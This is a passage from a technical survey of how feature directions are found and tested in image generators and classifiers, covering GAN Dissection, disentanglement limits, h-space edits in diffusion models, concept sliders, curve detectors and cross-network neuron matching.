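In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues had already studied single channels, which they call units, in progressive GANs trained on indoor and outdoor scenes. They compared each unit's activation map with an automatic segmentation of the picture. They scored agreement as the area where the unit is active and the object is present, divided by the area where either is true. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many colours and shapes, with a score of 0.34.

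A match is only a correlation, so they also intervened. They switched units off by setting them to zero, and on by setting them to their average value where the object is present. The causal effect of a set of units is

(average area of the object with the units on) − (average area with the units off)

Objects tended to depend on more than one unit. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to increase the effect while penalising large weights, and kept the 20 of 512 units with the highest weights.

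In "GAN Dissection", switching off 20 units linked to people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects from generated pictures of conference rooms. Doing the same for tables and chairs only made them smaller or fewer. The paper suggests that the generator may have nothing to draw in their place, because conference rooms without chairs are rare in its training data.

Switching on 20 "door" units in pictures of churches added doors that matched the building's style, but only in plausible places, not in the sky or on trees. The same change in the fourth layer had a larger effect on later layers near a building than near sky or trees, so the effect of these units depends on the surrounding image.

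The best-controlled result comes from switching off 20 units chosen by hand because they produced visible flaws. This lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.2 to 27.1. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.2.

These experiments and StyleSpace suggest that the axes matter in the middle of a generator, but that a single neuron rarely represents a whole object. A set of 20 units is itself a direction that uses only a few axes. What units match also depends on the layer. In the first layer of a living-room generator, almost no units matched objects. Many did in layers four to seven, while later units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

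### Why unlabelled images cannot fix the axes

Another line of research trains models so that each latent coordinate comes out meaningful. It mostly uses variational autoencoders (VAEs), which consist of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent coordinate. The decoder reconstructs the image from a vector z drawn at random from that distribution. *Learning in Factored Domains with Information-Constrained Visual Representations* (2023) gives the objective of a popular variant, the beta-VAE. Training maximises

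E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher for more accurate reconstructions. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q departs from a fixed distribution p, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Each coordinate then contributes

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A coordinate that carries no information about the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1 and adds no penalty. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.82 in an ordinary VAE, where β = 1, or 3.3 if β is 4. Using it lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) argued that this penalty, applied to images that densely cover continuous factors such as position, leads the model to separate those factors.

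In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that unlabelled images alone can't guarantee this. If z has at least two coordinates and they are independent, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. A generator that first undoes f and then applies G produces the same images as G, equally often.

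For bell curves, f can be a rotation. The probability density of z is proportional to

exp(−|z|²/2)

which depends only on the length of z, and rotation doesn't change lengths. Suppose that in G the first coordinate controls smiling and the second controls age. Rotating by 45 degrees gives a new generator

G′(z₁, z₂) = G(0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂, 0.71z₂ − 0.71z₁)

One step along the first coordinate of G′ raises smiling by 0.71 and lowers age by 0.71. No one could tell from the images alone, however many there were, whether G or G′ produced them.

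If f is a rotation, smiling still varies along a straight line. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as a uniform one, and for these f has to be nonlinear. For example, f can convert each uniform coordinate into a normally distributed one, rotate the result, and convert back. This turns the straight line for smiling into a curve, so without further assumptions, images don't guarantee that a factor has a direction.

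Locatello and colleagues accept that real data and real models may have structure that makes the task possible in practice. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE methods, six strengths of regularisation, 50 random seeds and seven datasets with known factors. The seeds and settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method. They found no way to pick out good models without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset. Better disentanglement also didn't reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

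### What the discovery methods assume

The theorem applies when only the images are available. GANSpace, SeFa, and Voynov and Babenko's method work from a trained generator, and they search for directions rather than meaningful coordinates.

Rotating the latent space doesn't change the edits SeFa finds. If R is the rotation, the first matrix A becomes AR⁻¹ and each eigenvector n becomes Rn, so a step along Rn in the rotated generator changes the picture exactly as a step along n did in the original. But SeFa assumes that the changes people care about are those that an early layer amplifies most. A generator with different weights could produce the same images and give different eigenvectors. Even for a single generator, if two eigenvalues are equal, SeFa doesn't determine which directions to use in the plane their eigenvectors span.

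GANSpace makes a similar assumption about variance. In StyleGAN2, positions along GANSpace's components are nearly independent, and each roughly follows a bell curve. Only their unequal variances distinguish the components from a rotated set, and there is no mathematical reason for the direction of largest variance to correspond to a word such as "gender".

The architecture can also make the coordinate axes differ from other directions. In BigGAN, people could interpret 66% of the coordinate axes but only 19% of random directions, although the latent vector z has the same distribution along both. This is probably because this version of BigGAN splits z into pieces and sends each piece to a different layer, so a step along one axis affects only one layer's input. The axes also matter in VAEs, because the encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate. If the amount of noise differs between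 coordinates, a rotation would make the noise correlated, which the encoder can't represent.

### How many directions people can name

Readers can't tell from a gallery of convincing edits how many directions someone rejected to assemble it. Härkönen and colleagues chose and named their edits by hand, using sliders. With 512 components and 171 possible ranges of consecutive layers, a StyleGAN2 generator offers 87,552 combinations, not counting the choice of step size.

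Shen and Zhou reported totals. They showed ten people the effects of 50 directions for each of three groups of layers in five generators, 750 directions in all. About 400 changed the pictures obviously, and 323 (43%) were meaningful. (The paper's caption has these two counts the other way round, which would mean that some directions had a meaning but no obvious effect.)

Wu and colleagues judged for themselves whether the channels they found were meaningful, and they admit that the count is subjective. They took the five most localised channels for each of nine regions, such as the nose or the background, and judged 82% of them meaningful. Of the top 20 for each region, they judged 57% meaningful.

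These counts don't measure whether people would agree on a name for a direction. Two people can both find it meaningful while one calls it "age" and the other "tiredness". Bau and colleagues did ask for names, collecting five to nine descriptions for each of the 512 units in one layer of a generator of living-room images. For 201 units (39%), at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace".

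People could agree on a name for a unit and still be wrong, because they saw only the 20 images that activated it most. In one case they agreed on "sofa" for a unit that mostly marked ceilings in a sample of 1,000 images. The 39% figure would also be more informative if compared with the same count for random directions in that layer, since Voynov and Babenko's judges could interpret 29% of random directions for celebrity faces.

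The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still presents GANSpace's components as a route to more interpretable control. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGandr*, object to using one set of components for an entire latent space, because a straight line can leave the region of realistic images if that region is curved. They computed separate components for each neighbourhood and had people recreate a target image, which tests whether people can use the directions without naming them. They report that local components kept the chosen points closer to the realistic region and gave people better control than an existing interface that uses global components. If so, a name such as "age" may belong to a different direction in each part of the space.

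## Directions in diffusion models

A GAN turns its latent vector, z, into an image in a single pass. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, often in 1,000 steps, so several different vectors could serve as the equivalent of z. Researchers have found feature directions in most of them.

### Removing noise step by step

Training mixes an image x₀ with random noise n. At step t the mixture is

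xₜ = √αₜ x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) n

where αₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last step, T. A network called the denoiser receives xₜ and t and learns to predict n. If ε is its prediction, solving for the image gives the estimate

P(ε) = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) ε) / √αₜ

To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and steps repeatedly from xₜ to

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ P(ε) + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) ε

which mixes the estimated image with slightly less noise than before. This version, called DDIM, uses no randomness after the start, so one can also run it backwards to find the initial noise for a real photograph. Other versions add fresh noise at every step.

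Such a model has at least four candidates for a latent space:

- the initial noise, which has as many numbers as the image and determines the whole picture in DDIM
- the denoiser's activations, which are different at every step
- the text embedding, in models that take a prompt
- the compressed image space, in models such as Stable Diffusion, which remove noise from a compressed image and then decode it into pixels

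### Shifting the bottleneck

The initial noise in a diffusion model most resembles a GAN's latent vector z, but it is hard to edit. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) note in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* that adjusting the noise to fit a text description distorts the image or changes the wrong thing. They edited the denoiser's activations instead.

Their denoisers were U-Nets, which shrink the image to a coarse grid with many channels and then enlarge it, while skip connections carry fine detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Kwon and colleagues called the activations at the coarsest point h-space. In one typical face model, an image has 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 numbers and h-space has 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 at each step.

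Adding a vector Δh to the bottleneck changes the predicted noise from ε to some ε̃. If ε̃ replaces ε in both terms of the sampling rule, the two changes nearly cancel. Take a single pixel with xₜ = 1, ε = 0.5, αₜ = 0.36 and αₜ₋₁ = 0.3636. The estimate P is 1, and the next value is 1.002. If an edit lowers the predicted noise to 0.2, P rises to 1.4, but the noise term falls by almost as much as the image term rises, and the next value is 1.004. Kwon and colleagues therefore used the edited prediction only in the first term:

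xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ P(ε̃) + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) ε

The next value is now 1.243. This rule is called the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. To add a smile, the method applies Asyrp from step 1,000 down to step 513, continues with the ordinary rule, and adds fresh noise over the last 167 steps to improve image quality. Newer editing methods such as *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) build on this three-stage procedure.

The asymmetry turned out to be optional. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) applied the shift to both terms and could still edit images, though the effect was weaker. The calculation covers only one step, and small changes can add up over hundreds of steps, so this result doesn't contradict it.

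To find Δh, Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, a network that embeds images and texts in the same space. Let ΔT be the offset from "face" to "smiling face" and ΔI the offset from the original image to the edited one. They minimised

1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

plus a penalty for changing the image too much. The method thus relies on an offset between two text embeddings to find a direction in another network.

### Testing whether one shift works everywhere

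In most of these experiments, a small network computed the shift Δh from the current activations and the step number, so each image could get its own shift. To call smiling a direction in h-space, we need to show that the same shift produces a smile in many images.

Kwon and colleagues optimised a shift that added a smile to one image, and the same shift added smiles to other images. When they optimised a shift applied directly to the predicted noise instead, it distorted the other images. Averaging the shifts from 20 images gave almost the same edits as using each image's own shift.

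Scaling a shift changed the strength of the edit, and negative multiples reversed it, even though they were not used in training. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" produced all three changes together. Adding a random vector as long as the smile shift changed the picture only slightly, so the smile was not just an effect of disturbing the bottleneck.

They also averaged the shift over time steps and used this one vector throughout the editing stage. The results were similar, apart from small differences in details such as hair. The results matched less closely for edits that took faces outside the training data, such as turning them into Pixar characters. These edits need a longer editing stage, and the shifts moved further from their average as generation went on. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that clusters of images by different artists stay well separated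 in h-space at four time steps, which suggests that the space also holds stable information about style.

Nearly all the evidence for these properties comes from pictures. Kwon and colleagues didn't measure, for instance, how closely the amount of smiling follows the length of the shift. They asked 80 people to compare edits made with their method, Asyrp, with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. People preferred Asyrp in 95% of comparisons for ordinary face edits, 63% for edits outside the training data and 77% for churches. These results show that the edits look good, but give little evidence about whether the space is linear.

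Results from a model trained on ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs, suggest a limit on learning edits. The model's latents differed for a single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange, so Kwon and colleagues had to collect similar images before they could learn an edit such as turning an orange into an apple.

### Directions from labels and principal components

Haas and colleagues applied the main GAN methods to h-space. For the labelled version, they generated faces, scored them with a classifier and averaged the differences between high-scoring and low-scoring examples. The smile direction became stable after a few labelled examples, while getting a similar result from the initial noise took more than 200.

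They removed the overlap between the entangled directions by projection, as InterFaceGAN does. They then edited 100 random faces along each direction, repeated this ten times, and measured the changes with CLIP. The table gives the change in the intended attribute and the largest change in any of the other four.

| Edit | Intended change, before projection | Largest side effect | Intended change, after projection | Largest side effect |
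|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Haas and colleagues used different kinds of prompts for different attributes, so the values of 0.38 for glasses and 0.36 for hats may not be comparable. Comparing the same attribute before and after projection is safer. Projection cut the glasses edit's effect on age from 0.68 to 0.13 but raised its effect on hats from 0.14 to 0.36. This may be because projection uses the ordinary dot product, which suits a GAN's latent vector z but not necessarily activations.

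To find directions without labels, Haas and colleagues computed principal components of the bottleneck activations separately at every step, then joined components of the same rank across steps into one direction. Several of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length changed the image little, and longer ones ruined it. Models trained on churches and bedrooms had less interpretable components. They suggest that the method works best on aligned data, such as faces that all occupy the same place in the frame.

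### Jacobian directions near one image

Principal components mostly gave global changes. To find local ones, such as closing the eyes, Haas and colleagues looked for the small changes to h that most affect the denoiser's output for one particular image. If J is the Jacobian of the predicted noise with respect to h, a small step v changes the prediction by about Jv. The directions with the largest effect are the top eigenvectors of JᵀJ, also called the top right singular vectors of J. SeFa, the GAN method, also uses top eigenvectors, but computes them from a weight matrix.

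SeFa's matrix is the same for every image, but the denoiser's J changes from image to image because the denoiser is nonlinear. For example, suppose a network maps (h₁, h₂) to (h₁², h₂). At h = (3, 1), a small step along the first axis changes the output six times as much as an equal step along the second. At h = (0.1, 1), a small step along the second axis has five times the effect of one along the first, so the top direction has switched from the first axis to the second.

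For the face model, J has about 6.4 billion entries, too many to compute directly. Haas and colleagues used power iteration, which starts from a random v and repeatedly replaces it with a rescaled JᵀJv until it converges to the top direction. Automatic differentiation can compute JᵀJv without storing J. They could also restrict the output to a marked region, such as the mouth, to find directions that mainly change that region.

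They found directions that opened and closed the mouth and eyes or raised the eyebrows. In their examples, directions computed for one face had similar effects on others. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, and they gave no success rate. The directions may transfer because the faces are aligned, so every mouth occupies roughly the same cells of the grid.

In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea one stage earlier, looking for the changes to the noisy image xₜ that most affect h. They measured the length of a step v as |Jv| instead of |v|, where J is now the Jacobian of h with respect to xₜ. Under this measure, called a pullback metric, a step that barely changes the bottleneck is short, however many pixels it alters. These directions are also specific to one point in the space, and a person still has to name them.

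### Singular vectors of a single latent

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition*, used singular vectors in a different way. They decomposed the compressed noisy image itself. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, each channel of this image is a 64 × 64 table X, which one can write as

X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a pattern down the columns multiplied by a pattern along the rows, and the singular value s sets its strength. Changing s₁ moves the latent along the direction u₁v₁ᵀ. Wang and colleagues found that such changes could alter a person's gender or pose when made at noisy steps, while at later, cleaner steps they altered details such as the texture of a belt.

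These directions don't carry over to other images. The attributes attached to each singular vector seemed random, and gender could be adjusted in one example but not in another. Copying a single singular vector into another latent didn't transfer its attribute. Wang and colleagues instead transferred attributes by combining 32 singular vectors from each of two latents and training a small network to predict the vectors' strengths.

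Wang and colleagues compared their edits with those of Park, Kwon and colleagues on four attributes. Their edits matched the text better on all four, as measured by CLIP. They also claim the smallest perceptual change to the original image for three attributes, but their table supports this for only two. For "female", the change was 0.33, compared with 0.07 for the older method. They argue that the edited latent stays closer to the original than to the target, but their proof compares only upper bounds on the two distances, which doesn't establish the claim. Their method was also sensitive to the random seed.

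### Sliders made of weights

Concept Sliders (Gandikota et al., 2023) change the model's weights. A slider is a low-rank adaptor (LoRA), a small learned matrix added to an existing weight matrix. The user chooses an attribute, such as age, and scales the addition up or down.

A simple slider replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + αuvᵀ. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

Wx + α(v · x)u

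If u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0), the slider shifts the output for the input (2, 1) by (0, 2α) but doesn't change the output for (0, 3). Adding a fixed activation vector would shift both outputs equally. Here the slider always moves the output along u, but with a higher-rank matrix, the direction of the shift also depends on the input. A slider is therefore a direction in weight space. A smooth age slider shows that the model can vary age continuously, but not that its activations contain an age direction.

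SliderSpace, a 2025 follow-up by Gandikota and co-authors, finds controls without needing named attributes. It generates many images of a concept, computes the principal components of their CLIP embeddings and bases its controls on them. In *ELROND* (2026), Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues object that this organises the images by how CLIP represents them. If CLIP's embeddings barely reflect a kind of variation, SliderSpace is likely to miss it even if the generator produces it often.

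### Directions in the text embedding

ELROND takes its directions from the generator itself. Given a prompt such as "A picture of a cat", it works as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 images from the same prompt and pick two of them.
2. Add noise to the first and let the denoiser estimate the clean image.
3. Measure the squared distance from this estimate to the second image.
4. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the embedding of the word "cat".
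5. Repeat this until there are 10,000 gradients, then reduce them to a smaller set of directions with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder.

The gradient is 2Jᵀ(f − z) by the chain rule. Here f is the estimate, z is the second image and J is the Jacobian of f with respect to the embedding. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any difference between the images that the embedding can't influence. An edit adds a multiple of a direction to the embedding of "cat".

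Skierś and colleagues first tested the method on a small model of coloured shapes, where they knew which directions should matter. The recovered directions covered at least 94% of the correct subspace for all three shapes, but for circles, 27% of the recovered subspace lay outside the correct one.

The next experiments used SDXL, a large text-to-image model, and SDXL-DMD, a faster version trained to imitate it. Moving the embedding of "cat" along a discovered direction changed the picture by 0.230 on a perceptual scale, compared with 0.068 for a random direction of equal length. The other four concepts tested had similar ratios. These results confirm that the directions affect the output, as expected of directions built from gradients, but they don't show that people can interpret them.

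Other tests bear more directly on meaning. A vision-language model judged that 97.7% of image pairs made with the sparse autoencoder's directions differed mainly in the concept's own attributes, against 94.0% for SliderSpace. The gap is small, and a human check would be more convincing. Skierś and colleagues also asked 40 people to compare images, and the participants preferred ELROND's for diversity and creativity.

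The faster model produces less varied images than SDXL, and adding random combinations of three directions restored much of the variety. For dogs, this reduced a standard measure of distance between its images and SDXL's from 50.25 to 25.13, while SliderSpace reduced it to 38.25. Directions found in SDXL reduced it slightly further, to 24.06, so they transferred between these two closely related models. Skierś and colleagues acknowledge that some of their directions have no clear interpretation, and that changing one word's embedding can affect other parts of the picture.

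### Prompts as labels

In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) avoid the problem of naming directions by giving a model a text prompt, recording the bottleneck activations and using the prompt as their label. Activations from ordinary denoising are noisy and depend heavily on the time step, unlike the trained shifts that Kwon and colleagues found to be consistent over time. Zeng and colleagues therefore use an adaptor that lets the model predict the final image in one step, and record the activations during that step.

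To measure gender bias, they computed

d(female doctor, doctor) − d(male doctor, doctor)

where d is 1 minus the cosine between the activations for two prompts. A positive value means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male one. They did this for ten professions and used CLIP to count how many images from neutral prompts showed women.

| Profession | Stable Diffusion 1.5: difference | Images of women (%) | SDXL: difference | Images of women (%) |
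|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58 | 0.0107 | 60 |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45 | 0.0371 | 23 |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12 | 0.0185 | 3 |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2 | 0.0917 | 0 |

Across all ten professions, their published figures give a correlation of about −0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL, so the distances imperfectly track what the models draw. For example, chefs are closer to neutral than doctors on this measure, but the images show chefs as women much less often than doctors. The results also depend on wording. In SDXL, replacing "female" and "male" with "Ms." and "Mr." gave results that correlated at only 0.50 with the originals.

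Zeng and colleagues tested for a shared gender direction, which distances between prompts don't establish. They subtracted the activation for "a portrait of a man" from that for "a portrait of a woman" and added the difference while generating images of a king, a farmer and a scientist, and all three came out as women. This is the diffusion-model version of the king and queen analogy, and the evidence is again a few pictures.

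### The comparison with GANs

According to *ColorwAI* (2024), it is "still under discussion" whether diffusion models have a suitable semantic latent space. Their latents are commonly considered harder to interpret than those of GANs. The evidence for this is strong for the initial noise, where finding a smile direction takes many more examples than in h-space. It is much weaker for h-space in face models, where principal components, averaged differences and projection all work roughly as they do in GANs. GAN directions also have side effects and work only over a limited distance.

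Unlike a GAN's latent vector, which usually determines nearly the whole picture, h-space determines only part of it. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two face images while keeping the noise the same, the images exchanged gender and other prominent attributes but kept their backgrounds. The skip connections and the noise determine the rest, which may be why Kwon and colleagues' edits seldom changed peripheral objects.

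The poor results on churches and bedrooms are harder to interpret because they could reflect the varied data rather than the type of model. Many GAN directions for scenes also have no clear meaning. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same images and have the same people judge a random sample of directions from each, which none of these diffusion studies did.

### Transformer-based generators

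Much of this evidence comes from U-Nets. Many newer image generators use transformers, which usually keep the same number of image positions from layer to layer and so have no obvious counterpart to the U-Net's bottleneck. Zeng and colleagues expect that their ways of comparing prompts could carry over to transformers, but they left finding a suitable space there to future work.

The text embedding doesn't depend on the denoiser's architecture. Skierś and colleagues report that ELROND also works on Flux Schnell, a transformer-based generator, where they searched a joint text embedding with 4,096 dimensions instead of SDXL's 2,048. Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions inside the denoiser. In 2025, Huang and co-authors applied them to diffusion transformers, using a version that accounts for the time step. *CASL* (2026) studies sparse latents aligned with named concepts,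 but its comparison with Asyrp uses a U-Net face model.

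## Neurons that recur across vision networks

Bau and colleagues found that single units in a GAN can match visible things such as tables. Image classifiers have such units too, and researchers report finding some of them in every vision model they have studied closely. This recurrence is the third observation behind the idea of feature directions. To establish it, researchers have to show what a neuron in one network detects, and then that a neuron in another network detects the same thing.

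As in the image generators, "neuron" here usually means a channel, which has one activation per position in the image, and the basis is usually privileged.

### Labelling what a neuron responds to

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They wanted to show that many kinds of curve cause these neurons to fire, that little else does, and that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

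Researchers usually start by looking at the images that activate a neuron most. For neuron 379, many of these showed clocks, so one could have mistaken it for a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues therefore sampled images from the whole range of activations. The strongest activations came from curves at one particular angle, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Images that left the neuron near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arcs. Curves turned by more than 45 degrees produced the most negative values before the ReLU.

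Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. When the neuron fired strongly, the image almost always contained a suitable curve. But the neuron was active in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly. Most of the images labelled as curves seemed to produce weak firing or none, which Cammarata and colleagues attribute partly to labelling errors. They did not estimate what share of all curves the neuron detects, because those errors would dominate the result.

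They preferred to weight each case by its activation. If a neuron outputs 10 for each of 1,000 images and 500 for each of another 20, the strong responses are about 2% of the cases but half of the total output. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's output.

They argue that many of the remaining images contained faint curves that the labeller had missed. To reveal these curves, they multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight into neuron 379, then generated a picture that would activate those neurons in the same proportions. The pictures showed curves, but the weights are themselves arranged in a curve, so this method might also produce curves from noise.

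### Synthetic images

Photographs can't fully separate curves from the things that usually appear with them. One alternative is feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase a neuron's activation, so everything added to the picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. For the curve neurons, this always produced pictures of curves, even when Cammarata and colleagues also optimized for variety. But these images are extreme, and a neuron may behave differently on ordinary ones.

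A tuning curve shows how a neuron's response changes as one property of the image varies. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron, its response faded and that of the neuron for the next angle rose. They also drew simple curves with chosen angles and radii, some of which activated neuron 379 by up to 24 standard deviations more than its average on photographs. The neuron responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect. But barely visible changes in a drawing could shift its activation by several standard deviations.

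They also checked whether the neurons respond to any shape that runs in the right direction. Sharp angles produced some response when one side lined up with part of the preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. Straight edges produced a partial response in a narrow range of orientations. The neurons therefore respond in proportion to how closely a shape resembles the preferred curve, so the line between curves and other shapes is partly a matter of judgement.

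Synthetic images can also be misleading. In them, a neuron in the following layer looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other orientations. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

### Reading the weights

A neuron's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so its weights may show how it detects curves. Take a toy neuron for an arch, which rises on the left, is flat at the top and falls on the right. Its inputs are earlier detectors for rising, flat and falling lines, with these weights:

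- on the left, 1 for rising and −1 for falling
- in the middle, 1 for flat
- on the right, 1 for falling and −1 for rising

An arch gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A horizontal line gives 1, because only the middle matches. A valley gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The toy neuron reproduces the weak response to straight edges and the negative response to curves facing the wrong way.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found this kind of pattern in InceptionV1. At each point along the preferred curve, the weights are positive from earlier detectors of similar orientation and negative from detectors of the opposite orientation. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used these ideas to set the weights of an artificial network by hand. Its curve neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the real ones do, across a range of radii and angles. The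 mechanism is therefore enough to explain most of the behaviour, although the real neurons also have many small, unexplained weights.

The same tools show that some neurons have no single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so the neuron isn't responding to a shared trait. Olah and colleagues also traced a neuron that detects cars by their wheels at the bottom and windows at the top into the next layer, where the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the earlier layer had a separate car neuron, an inability to tell cars from dogs can't explain the mixing. They interpreted this as superposition, which works here as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

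None of this shows how much a neuron matters to the classifier's answer. The neuron's outgoing weights give a clue. Curve neurons, for example, connect to detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. A more direct test is to change the neuron and observe the output, as Bau and colleagues did when they switched off units in GANs.

### A feature that nobody expected

Researchers might see curve detectors because they expect a vision system to have them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes a less obvious family of fifteen neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other, such as a bird's feathers against an out-of-focus background. Each neuron prefers a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle.

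Each detector's weights divide its main inputs into two groups, one that responds to fine patterns and one that responds to coarse patterns, regardless of orientation. The detector combines the two groups with opposite signs on its two sides. In the next layer, many of the neurons that rely on these detectors help detect object boundaries, including eight of the 20 with the strongest connections from them.

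Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, three other classifiers with different architectures. In all four networks, the neurons occurred between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In the three other networks whose weights they examined, the detectors again combined a fine-pattern component with a coarse-pattern one. When neurons in two networks share this construction as well as similar responses, it is less likely that they only seem alike because the same label has been applied loosely.

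### The universality claim

Olah and colleagues proposed universality as the third of three "speculative claims" about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. They showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also reported seeing a couple of early features in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet.

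"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reported curve detectors in four vision networks, but called this evidence "anecdotal" and left open whether such features were the rule or the exception. Curve detectors are a favourable example because they appear early in the network and respond to a simple shape. Finding them in all four networks doesn't show what share of neurons have a counterpart in other networks.

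Comparing every neuron by how its activations correlate with others can match neurons that represent different features. Olah and colleagues point out that a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies could have highly correlated activations. They wanted researchers to characterise several features carefully, find the same features in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them. The work on high-low frequency detectors did part of this for one family of features.

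Some shared peculiarities also support the claim. Curve neurons in many models, including models trained on Places365, respond to short lines at right angles to the curve. Nobody would include this "combing" in the definition of a curve detector, so researchers can't have produced the match by choosing neurons that fit their definition. One proposed explanation is that many curved objects, such as clocks and spoked wheels, have such lines. If so, the neurons match because the training photographs have similar content. This is compatible with universality, but a network trained on very different images might not learn the same features. Schubert and colleagues accept that someone could construct a dataset from which high-low frequency detectors wouldn't arise.

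### Matching every neuron in a layer

Li and colleagues had already compared whole layers in 2015, which avoids choosing striking examples. They trained four networks on ImageNet with almost the same architecture as AlexNet, differing only in their random starting weights. The networks were about equally good, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues ran two of them on the same images and computed the correlation between every neuron i in a layer of the first network and every neuron j in the same layer of the second:

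c(i, j) = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Yⱼ − νⱼ)] / (σᵢ τⱼ)

X and Y are the activations in the two networks, μ and ν are their averages, σ and τ are their standard deviations, and E is the average over images and positions. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so two neurons can be perfectly correlated even if one always gives twice the output of the other.

The next step is to choose partners, and the method matters. Suppose two networks have two neurons each, with these correlations:

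| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If we match each neuron in network A to the neuron in network B it correlates with most, A1 and A2 both match B1, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.8, and B2 is left unmatched. To pair them one to one, we could start with the highest correlation. This pairs A1 with B1 and leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives the highest total, 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, although A1 is no longer paired with the neuron it correlates with most.

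Li and colleagues matched neurons in two ways. They let each neuron take its best match, even if another neuron had the same one, and they also found the best one-to-one pairing. For most neurons in the first layer, the two methods agreed. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. They suggest that networks may have different numbers of neurons for the same thing. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one pairing will give the sixth an almost unrelated partner.

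The best-matched pairs in the first layer had correlations close to 1, and the worst about 0.3. Because correlation can miss some kinds of dependence, the matching was repeated with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one activation reduces uncertainty about the other. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

### Neurons that match only as a group

A neuron without a partner might still correspond to a combination of neurons. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting the second network's activations y from the first network's activations x with a matrix W, chosen to minimise

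|y − Wx|² + λ Σ |Wᵢⱼ|

The second term penalises nonzero weights, so a larger λ forces the prediction to use fewer neurons. The table compares this prediction with single-neuron matching.

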